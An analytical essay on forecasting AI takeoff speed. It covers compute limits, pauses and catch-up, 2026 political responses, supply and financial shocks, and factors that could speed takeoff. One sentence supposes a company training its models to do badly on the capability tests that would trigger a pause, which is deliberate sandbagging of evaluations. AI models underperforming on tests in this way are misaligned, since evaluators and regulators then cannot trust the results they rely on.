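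Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute to develop new models. Under the compute-share rule, it could use only 5%. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the company's effective development compute would fall from 60% to 10%, a sixth of its original level.

Under Greenblatt's formula, how much this slows software progress depends on whether people or AIs do the research. If people do it, only experiments are cut back, and progress falls to (1/6)^0.45, or about 45% of its old speed. If AIs do all of it, running on the same chips as the experiments, labour also falls to a sixth, and so does progress. A stage of takeoff that would have taken 12 months with people doing the research now takes 27, and a later stage that would have taken one month with AIs doing everything takes six.

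The rule slows the later stage proportionally more but adds only five months to it, compared with 15 months to the earlier stage. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback because it would prefer the extra time late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with alignment.

A rule requiring a nine-month wait before using models for research, by contrast, would slow a fast takeoff more than a slow one. A nine-month-old model provides 71% as much help as a new one if AI's contribution to research doubles every 18 months, but only an eighth as much if it doubles every three months. The rule would hardly affect a slow takeoff, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose it.

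Some of these limits would make the impact takeoff faster. A company that has to use 70% of its compute to serve customers may cut prices until customers use all of that share. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, builds this effect into its definition of pacing. If a company's automated research passed a risk threshold, the government would encourage the company to move resources elsewhere, for example into new applications of AI. Capabilities would then grow more slowly, but their effects on the economy would arrive sooner.

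### Catching up after a pause

A two-year pause can delay AI by less than two years. Suppose hardware and software each improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. A pause stops training and software research for two years, but factories keep making chips. The first training run afterwards can use nine times as much compute as the last one before the pause, which equals one year of normal progress. The pause therefore delays AI by only one year, and a year's worth of progress comes all at once when training resumes.

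The result depends on what the pause covers:

| What stops for two years | Growth in effective compute at the restart | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 81 times | None |
| Training and software research | 9 times | 1 year |
| Training and growth in hardware | 9 times | 1 year |
| Training, software research and half the growth in hardware | 3 times | 1.5 years |
| All three | None | 2 years |

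With growth measured in orders of magnitude, the rule is

net delay = length of pause × (growth stopped ÷ total growth)

Some AI progress would probably continue during a real pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate training data in advance, and that people would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

Even the one-year delay may shrink after the company restarts. At that point it has as much effective compute as it would have had after one year without a pause, but its software is less advanced and it has three times as many chips, so it can run three times as many experiments. In Greenblatt's formula this makes software progress 1.64 times as fast, so effective compute grows about 1.3 times as fast overall. If the rest of takeoff would have lasted two years, it now lasts about 18 months, which makes up half the delay. A pause that ended before AI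 could automate 20% of tasks would delay the start of takeoff but shorten takeoff itself.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson applies this argument to Plan A, which pauses software progress around 2030 while the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

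The last figure is hard to believe, because a single experiment that took a week regardless of how many chips a company had would rule it out. But the direction seems right. Davidson also identifies a worse case, in which the plan could enable an intelligence explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented.

Plan A proposes that each country build its data centres where the other could destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the destruction, because both would lose their data centres and would also have to destroy chip factories and most of their new robot industry to stop a cheat from rebuilding.

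Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later, but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones. On the other hand, software leaks more easily to secret projects, and larger models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning they can't. He isn't sure which approach is better overall.

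### Alarm in 2026

One reason to expect a slowdown is that fast progress frightens people. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. After METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

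Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also responded to the alarm by pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

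The proposal closest to the terms of a takeoff model is a December draft of the SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties. Under the draft, a federal agency could limit how quickly the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the inputs companies use to develop them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point out that the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A modeller could represent a limit on inputs by lowering a parameter, but a limit on capability growth would make much of the model unnecessary because the law would set the speed directly.

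### Rivalry and profit

Calling for a slowdown is much easier than starting one. Anthropic was speeding up in the same months that Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Chan and Huamani report that the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. This shows how much momentum a company would have to give up to slow down. The timing is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because METR's figures covered a whole year and Amodei published his essay less than two months before the assessment period ended.

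Companies also worry about China. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues for tighter export controls to protect America's advantage in compute, and says this would make it easier to work with China on safety. A longer lead would give American companies more time to slow down, but a government that had spent years defending its lead might be reluctant to use it for a slowdown.

In the United States, the December bills were still proposals when Hashim and colleagues described them. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer. If the Act passed, the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole full-speed takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example. The White House has moved faster on a smaller matter, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety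 auditors.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission is better placed to delay a release in Europe than to slow the research behind it.

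An international deal would be harder still. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes a worried American president could act alone. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that it was still good to recommend the best course even though the audience would probably not listen. As an illustration, if the plan had a 20% chance of delaying superintelligence by ten years, it would move the average arrival date back by two years. The median would move much less, to what would otherwise have been about the 63rd percentile, so a forecaster who reports only a median could leave out Plan A and appear only slightly wrong.

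Slowdowns of weeks or months are much more likely than pauses of years. Developers have already held back some training for weeks after embarrassing incidents, and a worse incident could plausibly lead to a pause of several months. Nothing companies or governments did in 2026 suggests they would keep up a pause for years while a rival was catching up.

### When progress causes the slowdown

A modeller could add a pause at random to each simulation with some probability, but this would be wrong if fast progress makes a pause more or less likely.

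Suppose that takeoff at full speed is equally likely to last one year or five, and that there is a 40% chance overall of a two-year pause during it. If the pause is equally likely in both cases, the chance of a one-year takeoff falls from 50% to 30%. If a fast takeoff causes more alarm, so that the chance of a pause is 70% in the fast case and 10% in the slow one, the chance of a one-year takeoff falls to 15%. But governments may be too slow to pause a fast takeoff. If the chance of a pause is instead 10% in the fast case and 70% in the slow one, the chance of a one-year takeoff falls only to 45%.

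Both effects are plausible. People reacted to METR's report within days, while a law could take 18 months to apply. A moderately fast takeoff might therefore be the most likely to provoke an effective pause, because it would frighten people while leaving them time to act. Nobody can estimate these probabilities from past data, since no government has yet paused frontier AI development.

Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines and to call for a pause more urgently. If governments acted on that call, superintelligence wouldn't arrive on the predicted date, but the forecast of progress without a pause could still have been right.

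An expected pause could speed up AI development for a while, even if the government never imposed it. A company that expects a pause once AI reaches a certain level has a reason to buy chips, generate data and finish its largest training run first. It might also train its models to do badly on the tests that would trigger the pause, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

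## Wars, supply disruptions and financial crises

AI development can also slow down without anyone choosing to slow it. A war could stop shipments of chips, or a financial crash could leave companies unable to pay for them. The three main takeoff models include no such events. The Full Takeoff Model's projections of spending and the AI Futures Model's projections of computing power and staff contain no sudden falls. *GATE* calculates investment itself, but it makes fast expansion so expensive that its planner spreads purchases over time. Even thousands of simulations with different inputs therefore produce only smooth paths.

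Users can allow for shocks by lowering compute growth, but this spreads a small reduction across every year of every simulation, while a real shock would cause large losses concentrated in a few years. GATE also assumes by default that its planner has perfect foresight, so if a modeller added a blockade to the equations, the planner would stockpile chips in advance.

The growth rates in these projections come partly from years that included the pandemic and the chip shortage that followed, so the projections already allow for disruptions of about that size, but not for anything much worse.

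### How a shock reaches AI research

A blockade or a factory fire reduces the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones running. New chips matter a great deal because total computing capacity is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If a shock halved deliveries for a year, capacity would grow by a factor of 1.8 instead, leaving it four to five months behind. Researchers could keep working, but with less compute for experiments than they had expected.

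AI chips need fast memory, so a memory shortage can delay finished processors. Chip factories and data centres need reliable electricity, and Taiwan generates much of its power from imported gas.

Financial shocks act more slowly. If lenders stopped financing data centres, companies would probably still finish many of those under construction, and the largest loss of compute would come a year or two later. A recession could do similar damage by reducing customers' spending on AI, leaving developers with less money and making investors doubt their forecasts.

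### A 5% chance each year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone is four years away and that each year brings a 5% chance of a serious shock. The chance of at least one shock before the milestone is

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%

The table assumes that the original forecast is a bell curve centred on four years, and that every simulation has the same 19% chance of a single shock that delays the milestone by three years. This moves the average date back by 19% of 36 months, or about seven months. How far the rest of the forecast moves depends on how uncertain the original forecast was.

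| 80% range of the original forecast | Delay to the average | Delay to the median | Delay to the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 to 4.6 years | 6.7 months | 1.7 months | 28 months |
| 2.7 to 5.3 years | 6.7 months | 3.4 months | 20 months |
| 1.4 to 6.6 years | 6.7 months | 5.5 months | 12 months |

In the most precise forecast, the median hardly moves because 81% of the simulations contain no shock, and the midpoint still falls among them. The 90th percentile falls among the simulations with a shock, so it moves by more than two years. In the least precise forecast, the median moves nearly as far as the average. For the median of a precise forecast to move by close to three years, most simulations would need to contain a shock, which would require the yearly chance of a shock to be about 16% or more.

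A model's median can therefore be nearly right even though the model ignores wars and crashes, but its late tail is less reliable. The most precise forecast puts the chance of reaching the milestone within 4.6 years at 90%, when the true figure is about 73%.

Shocks are also more likely to occur during slow takeoffs than fast ones, because slow takeoffs last longer. If the chance of a shock is 5% a year, the chance of one during takeoff is 4% for a takeoff of 0.8 years (Davidson's 10th percentile) and 47% for one of 12.5 years (his 90th percentile). Like an early pause, a shock that ends before takeoff begins delays the milestones without necessarily lengthening takeoff.

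### What slower compute growth would cost

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much AI progress depends on continued growth in compute. It measured ability by METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially.

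In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. Here λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiment compute grow together, then

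growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, so each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven. Ten doublings, from an hour of work to about half a year, would take nearly 12 years instead of six.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In that scenario, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. AI that can do them with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

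The model was tested on different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since the language models within each family share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, but the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. If that pattern is real, the delays are longer, and AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Research done by AI is a bigger problem for the model, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues say the model is accurate only until such a takeoff begins. METR has since found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Unless extra experiment compute explains most of that, delays of four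 and seven years now look too long. They are a better guide to a world in which AI helps little with research.

The paper also describes a lasting slowdown, while many shocks are temporary. Under the same equation, one year without growth in compute would delay progress by about a year, or less if companies later made up the lost growth.

### Longer lead times

Compute growth may slow even without a shock. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

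| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

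Investors who are unsure of the returns will probably expand in steps, waiting to see whether each one pays off before taking the next. As lead times grow, each wait gets longer. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At its growth rate of about 2.2 times a year, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho's best guess was that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

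That five-year delay depends on how the lead times add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give about 2032. Edelman and Ho get a later date because they let the delays accumulate. Their figure of one year per tenfold increase is also rough. Elsewhere in the article they put it at eight months, and they consider four months plausible.

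Evidence from 2026 suggests that chipmakers can sometimes build faster. In October, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for almost every AI developer, announced another factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre chips. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that production should start in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. TSMC also brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. These waits are much shorter than four to five years, but TSMC was expanding at existing sites and had presumably done much of the planning before it told investors.

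Edelman and Ho expected developers to keep enlarging their training runs at the old pace for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute, and it is too early to say that they were wrong.

### The war on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, partly tested how AI development responds to a shock. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) describes the helium shortage that followed when Iran struck a gas plant in Qatar and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to carry away heat during manufacturing. According to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), chipmakers have no affordable substitute, since neon might cost 10,000 times as much. The United States had sold its federal helium reserve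 in 2024.

Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. It bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% in 2021 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

There is no sign that the helium shortage cut AI chip production much. Good Morning America reported in April that TSMC had a safety stock of helium and expected no near-term effect on its operations, although higher costs might reduce its profits. By July, the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). A chemist told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant, but one American chipmaker said a supplier had restricted its allocation.

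TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Higher prices can also raise revenue, so it is an imperfect measure of production. Epoch AI's estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year that included the war is better evidence. Capacity might have grown faster without the war, but any loss was too small to stand out.

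The war mostly cost chipmakers money because they had supplies in reserve and could find other suppliers. Those protections might not last through a longer crisis. In the spring, Manufacturing Dive reported that the Taiwanese government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last through at least May, which assured supply for a few weeks but not for a year-long crisis.

### The memory shortage

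AI itself caused the memory chip shortage of 2026. 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the surge in AI investment left even Apple short of memory chips, and that Apple warned rising costs would hurt its revenue and profit margins.

AI companies appear to have outbid other buyers for memory, so the shortage probably raised their costs more than it reduced their supply of chips. It is unknown how many more AI chips the industry could have made if memory had been plentiful.

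Memory shortages are more likely when AI is growing fast, so modellers shouldn't treat them as random events. GATE's rule that faster expansion costs disproportionately more is a reasonable way to represent them, but it leaves out the possibility that suppliers have no more memory to sell at any price.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

AI investment kept growing through the war, but the companies behind it now have less room to absorb a financial shock. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026. All of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their operations brought in.

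Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also promised to spend much more. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of their commitments. The total includes $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, according to the Chinese report *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (凤凰网, 2026). Meta has committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data centre leases that have not started yet, with payments spread over up to 30 years. Some of the five companies' commitments are unrelated to data centres, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's content licences.

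These commitments grew during the war. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* put Alphabet's total at about $900 billion in July, and by the end of October it was more than $1 trillion.

Companies that spend more than they earn depend on savings, lenders and shareholders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calculates that in one quarter Google spent $1.15 on chips, land and other large purchases for every dollar of cash its business generated. If it had no savings and could no longer borrow or sell shares, it would have to cut that spending by 13%. Oracle's capital spending reached 174% of its operating cash flow in the 2026 financial year (The Next Web, 2026), so it would have to cut 43% under the same conditions. Its credit rating is already one notch above junk. Payments on existing leases would still be due, so the cuts would fall mainly on new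 chips and buildings.

A crisis could also start with the AI developers. 金融界 points out that the investment boom depends partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money to honour their multi-year agreements to buy computing power. If they couldn't, the cloud companies' data centres would lose two of their largest customers.

On the other hand, unmet demand gives chip production some protection against a fall in orders. TSMC's chairman said in October that the gap between demand and supply was still large. If customers wanted 30% more chips than factories could make, total orders could fall by up to 23% before any factory had spare capacity, because buyers still waiting would take the chips that others gave up. Unmet demand gives no such protection against a blockade, which reduces deliveries straight away.

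The closest thing to a financial shock came on 30 October, when companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day, partly over worries about AI spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an economist who warns that trouble at these companies would spread through the whole market. Neither that one-day fall nor anything else in 2026 shows how the companies would behave if credit were scarce for a year.

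### Taiwan

A blockade of Taiwan would be much worse than the helium shortage because no stockpile or rival supplier could replace the island's factories for long. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips, the kind that do calculations, below 10 nanometres. That share has probably fallen since TSMC started making advanced chips in Arizona, but it won't fall quickly. 郑 reports that TSMC plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six elsewhere.

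If Taiwan made 90% of new AI chips and a blockade stopped all of them, the world's stock of computing power would grow by a factor of 1.16 in a year instead of 2.6. Each year of the blockade would set hardware growth back by about ten months. Epoch AI estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years. If fighting destroyed the existing factories, replacing them would take at least that long, and probably longer because so many of the people who know how to run them live in Taiwan. The three-year delay in the earlier example is therefore not extreme.

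The effect on takeoff would depend on when the blockade started. If it started before AI could do much research, progress would slow almost everywhere at once. If it started late in a takeoff driven by software, AI systems could keep doing research on existing chips, and the last six months of the takeoff might pass before the chip shortage mattered much.

### War as a reason to spend

War and rivalry can also bring more money into AI. Edelman and Ho suggest that enough political will, in the form of an "AI Manhattan Project", could shorten lead times. They cite xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build when about two years would have been typical for its size.

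But private companies already spend so much that a government would struggle to increase total investment by a large percentage. The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, less than 4% of the $828 billion that five companies plan to spend in 2026. Doubling that investment would take a government programme nearly as large as the US defence budget of about $1 trillion.

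Governments could probably do more by removing delays. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. A government that saw AI as essential to a war could waive these reviews or give data centres priority for electricity. It could also guarantee loans, which would keep construction going through a financial crisis.

Extra spending would not help much in a blockade of Taiwan, because the chips it was meant to buy could not be made. A war could speed up AI if it frightened governments into spending more but left Taiwan's factories running. If the war were over Taiwan itself, it would probably slow AI for years, however much the countries involved spent.

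## Omitted factors that could make takeoff faster

Most of the omissions covered so far would make takeoff slower than the models predict. Yet when the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, Eli Lifland adjusted its takeoff predictions to be faster. With his settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, which he raised to 30%, and a 43% chance of doing so within three years, which he raised to 60%.

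Lifland gave two main reasons to expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. The model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, manufacturing them and running the wider economy, and the possibility that companies with a huge AI workforce would switch to research that needs less computing power. He expected mistakes nobody had noticed yet to make takeoff slower on average, but he found the reasons for a faster one stronger.

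His adjustment lowers the probability of a takeoff longer than three years from 57% to 40%. Of those 17 percentage points, 13 go to takeoffs of one to three years and only 4 to takeoffs shorter than a year.

Brendan Halstead made a similar change in August 2026 to the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. He thought that accounting for automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely, so he capped the takeoff length in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. Takeoffs shorter than two years are unaffected. The chance of a takeoff longer than five years is halved, for example from 40% to 20%, which is a milder change than Halstead's remark suggests.

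### Chips that AI designs and makes

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. In the first, AI writes better software. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

The AI Futures Model contains only the first loop. It treats growth in computing power as a projection that AI progress can't change. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model adds the second loop but leaves out robots that build more robots and more chips. Davidson told Astral Codex Ten that the model was "already much too complicated to be thinking about robots".

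The money for more chips could arrive quickly. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a professional, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. Companies would then invest trillions of dollars in chip production. According to the article, the evidence for this chip-production loop is stronger than the evidence for the software loop, partly because doubling the number of chips doubles the computing power for both training and running AI. Earnings would probably fall as millions of AI workers competed for the same jobs, but they could fall a long way before a chip stopped paying for itself.

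Turning the money into chips takes longer, since Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced factory takes four to five years. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles the computing power a dollar buys about five times, a far better return than in software. But cumulative spending also builds up slowly. If growth in yearly spending suddenly rose from 5% to 17% a year, it would take about eight years for the cumulative total to grow faster than 10% a year.

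Robots add a further delay. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, more slowly than the technologies behind AI, and therefore predicts that industry will accelerate later and less sharply than AI. The first phase of the industrial acceleration wouldn't need robots, because AI would make human workers more productive by directing them. That phase could start early, but only at companies that let AI direct their staff.

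Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The world's AI computing capacity already grows faster than that, by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year, because chips get better and companies devote a rising share of investment to them. That share can't rise forever, so an automated economy would matter most in a takeoff long enough for chip spending to reach its limits.

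Explosive growth may not require full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that it becomes infinite in the equations. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. However, a takeoff driven by software alone could end in much less than six years.

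### Why slow takeoffs shorten more

The AI Futures Model's simulations help explain the pattern in Lifland's adjustment. In the median case at the model's release, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last, and in 17% it would take at most about 70% as long.

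Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Suppose also that automated chip design and production eventually double the pace of all remaining progress, but only after two years:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, software alone | With help from chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| The same length | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 20% longer | 13 years | 7.5 years |

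The fastest takeoff ends before the chips arrive, while the slowest becomes more than five years shorter. Lifland similarly thinks hardware and the wider economy could still bring superintelligence within three years if better research taste can't drive an accelerating takeoff by itself.

A fast takeoff would also be more likely if the two years started earlier. Davidson expected AI to do a significant share of hardware research years before it could do everything. In his median results, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.7 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.3 years when it is one year away. A developer that reached full automation in those conditions would already have a rapidly growing supply of computing power.

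So far, software is moving first. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The factory that TSMC announced in October 2026 should start production in the first half of 2028. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if software alone can drive an accelerating takeoff. On that schedule, nearly all the chips would come from factories that already exist or are under construction. AI might raise those factories' output, but it would have little time to build new ones.

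### Research that needs fewer chips

A developer with a million AI researchers would have far more labour per chip than any company has today. It could have them study old results more closely, work out the theory behind an idea before testing it, or look for questions that small experiments can answer. The three main models can't represent this change in research methods because they keep the importance of labour relative to computing power fixed throughout a simulation.

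In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so a hundred times the labour makes progress about 13 times as fast. If a change of research direction raised the exponent to 0.7, the same increase in labour would make progress about 25 times as fast.

That would roughly halve the time left in a takeoff that depended on software research. A six-year takeoff would lose three years and a six-month takeoff three months, so slow takeoffs would again lose more time. But a developer wouldn't have to wait for factories, so the change could also make a fast takeoff faster. It may explain some of the four points that Lifland added to takeoffs shorter than a year.

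One reason for doubt is that university researchers already work with few chips and have a strong incentive to find ideas that need little computing power, yet the companies with the largest data centres have stayed ahead. A million AI researchers might find ideas that a few thousand academics missed, but they would still struggle if a new method had to work at nearly full scale before anyone could trust it.

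The evidence from 2026 is thin and, if anything, points the other way. If Tadepalli is right about Anthropic's experiment compute, the company responded to more productive researchers by giving them more chips. That may be the easier choice while a company can still get more chips, and it doesn't show what a company would do once it couldn't get more. In August 2026, Lifland again predicted a faster takeoff than the model's, and the only primary reasons he named were automated hardware and the wider economy.

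### Sudden jumps in ability

In all three models, AI improves continuously as its inputs grow. Users of Davidson's model can make the improvement steep by narrowing the gap between 20% and 100% automation, but they can't add a sudden jump partway through a long takeoff.

Davidson gives a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity, meaning a leap worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. At his rough pace of half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress would be five orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is more than his best guess for the whole distance AI must cover during takeoff. Such leaps could account for up to six of the ten percentage points he added to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

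Smaller jumps are more likely. Another forecaster defines a jump as at least two years of progress arriving suddenly, perhaps equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 400. This forecaster puts the chance of such a jump at about 10% before AI can do all AI research, and about 20% before AI is far beyond human ability.

People who expect a sudden leap in AI capabilities often point to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged recently by evolutionary standards, but only humans went to the Moon, so perhaps a small improvement in a mind can have enormous effects. Paul Christiano objects that evolution did not select chimpanzees for engineering ability. AI developers work directly on the abilities they want, so they are less likely to miss small changes that would bring such large gains.

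Davidson tried to strengthen the argument with an imaginary history in which evolution selects animals for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then, by accident, humans, who run slowly but invent cars and rockets. In this history, the leap does occur in the quality that evolution was selecting for.

He found even this version only modestly persuasive, because the history is imaginary, it would be a single example, and evolution differs from AI research in important ways. He judged that such evidence would be two to three times as likely if a new technique could suddenly make AI improve much faster. Evidence of that strength would raise an initial 2% chance of such a technique to only about 5%.

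AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large discontinuities in technological progress have been rare, so anyone who expects one near human-level AI needs a reason to think AI will be unusual.

AI progress in 2026 was fast but not discontinuous in this sense. 杨 reports METR's finding that the yearly gain in Anthropic's combined test score rose from about 15 points to about 29. A jump of ten years' progress at the old rate would have been 150 points at once. Anthropic's models gained nearly two years' worth, through successive improvements over a year. That year is weak evidence about what will happen closer to full automation, where Davidson thought a leap might come.

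### New methods and stockpiled chips

Davidson's model assumes that developers reach full automation by improving current methods and using more computing power. Astral Codex Ten objects that a new kind of AI might not need the enormous training runs he forecasts, and that someone clever enough might discover it at any time, even with today's chips.

The existing stock of chips would make such a discovery especially powerful, because a developer could immediately run a huge number of copies of the new AI. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running one copy of it. Davidson gives the example of a four-month training run of 10^32 FLOP, after which the developer uses a tenth of that computing power to run AIs as researchers. If each needs 10^16 FLOP a second, the developer can run 100 million of them. Even if doubling software efficiency took four million years of one researcher's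 work, these AIs could do it in about a month.

His model allows for one use of spare computing power, letting a weaker AI think for longer. With his best-guess inputs, this brings full automation about five years closer. The model leaves out the possibility that a new method suddenly makes the same chips far more useful.

The later such a discovery comes, the more chips will be available to run it, as would also be true after a pause in training. If computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, a method discovered five years later could use about 120 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo therefore suspected in December 2025 that if advanced AI took a long time to arrive, the takeoff that followed would be extremely fast. He also expected that the first methods to reach the crucial abilities would waste a lot of computing power, leaving plenty of room for quick improvements.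 In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, earlier arrival generally goes with faster takeoff.

New methods, however, rarely work well at first. Developers have to learn how to use them on a large scale, which can turn a potential leap into several years of faster progress. The best recent example is reinforcement learning, which companies started using much more in 2024. Kokotajlo thought this was a very plausible reason AI had started mastering longer coding tasks at a faster pace, but the acceleration took years and many models.

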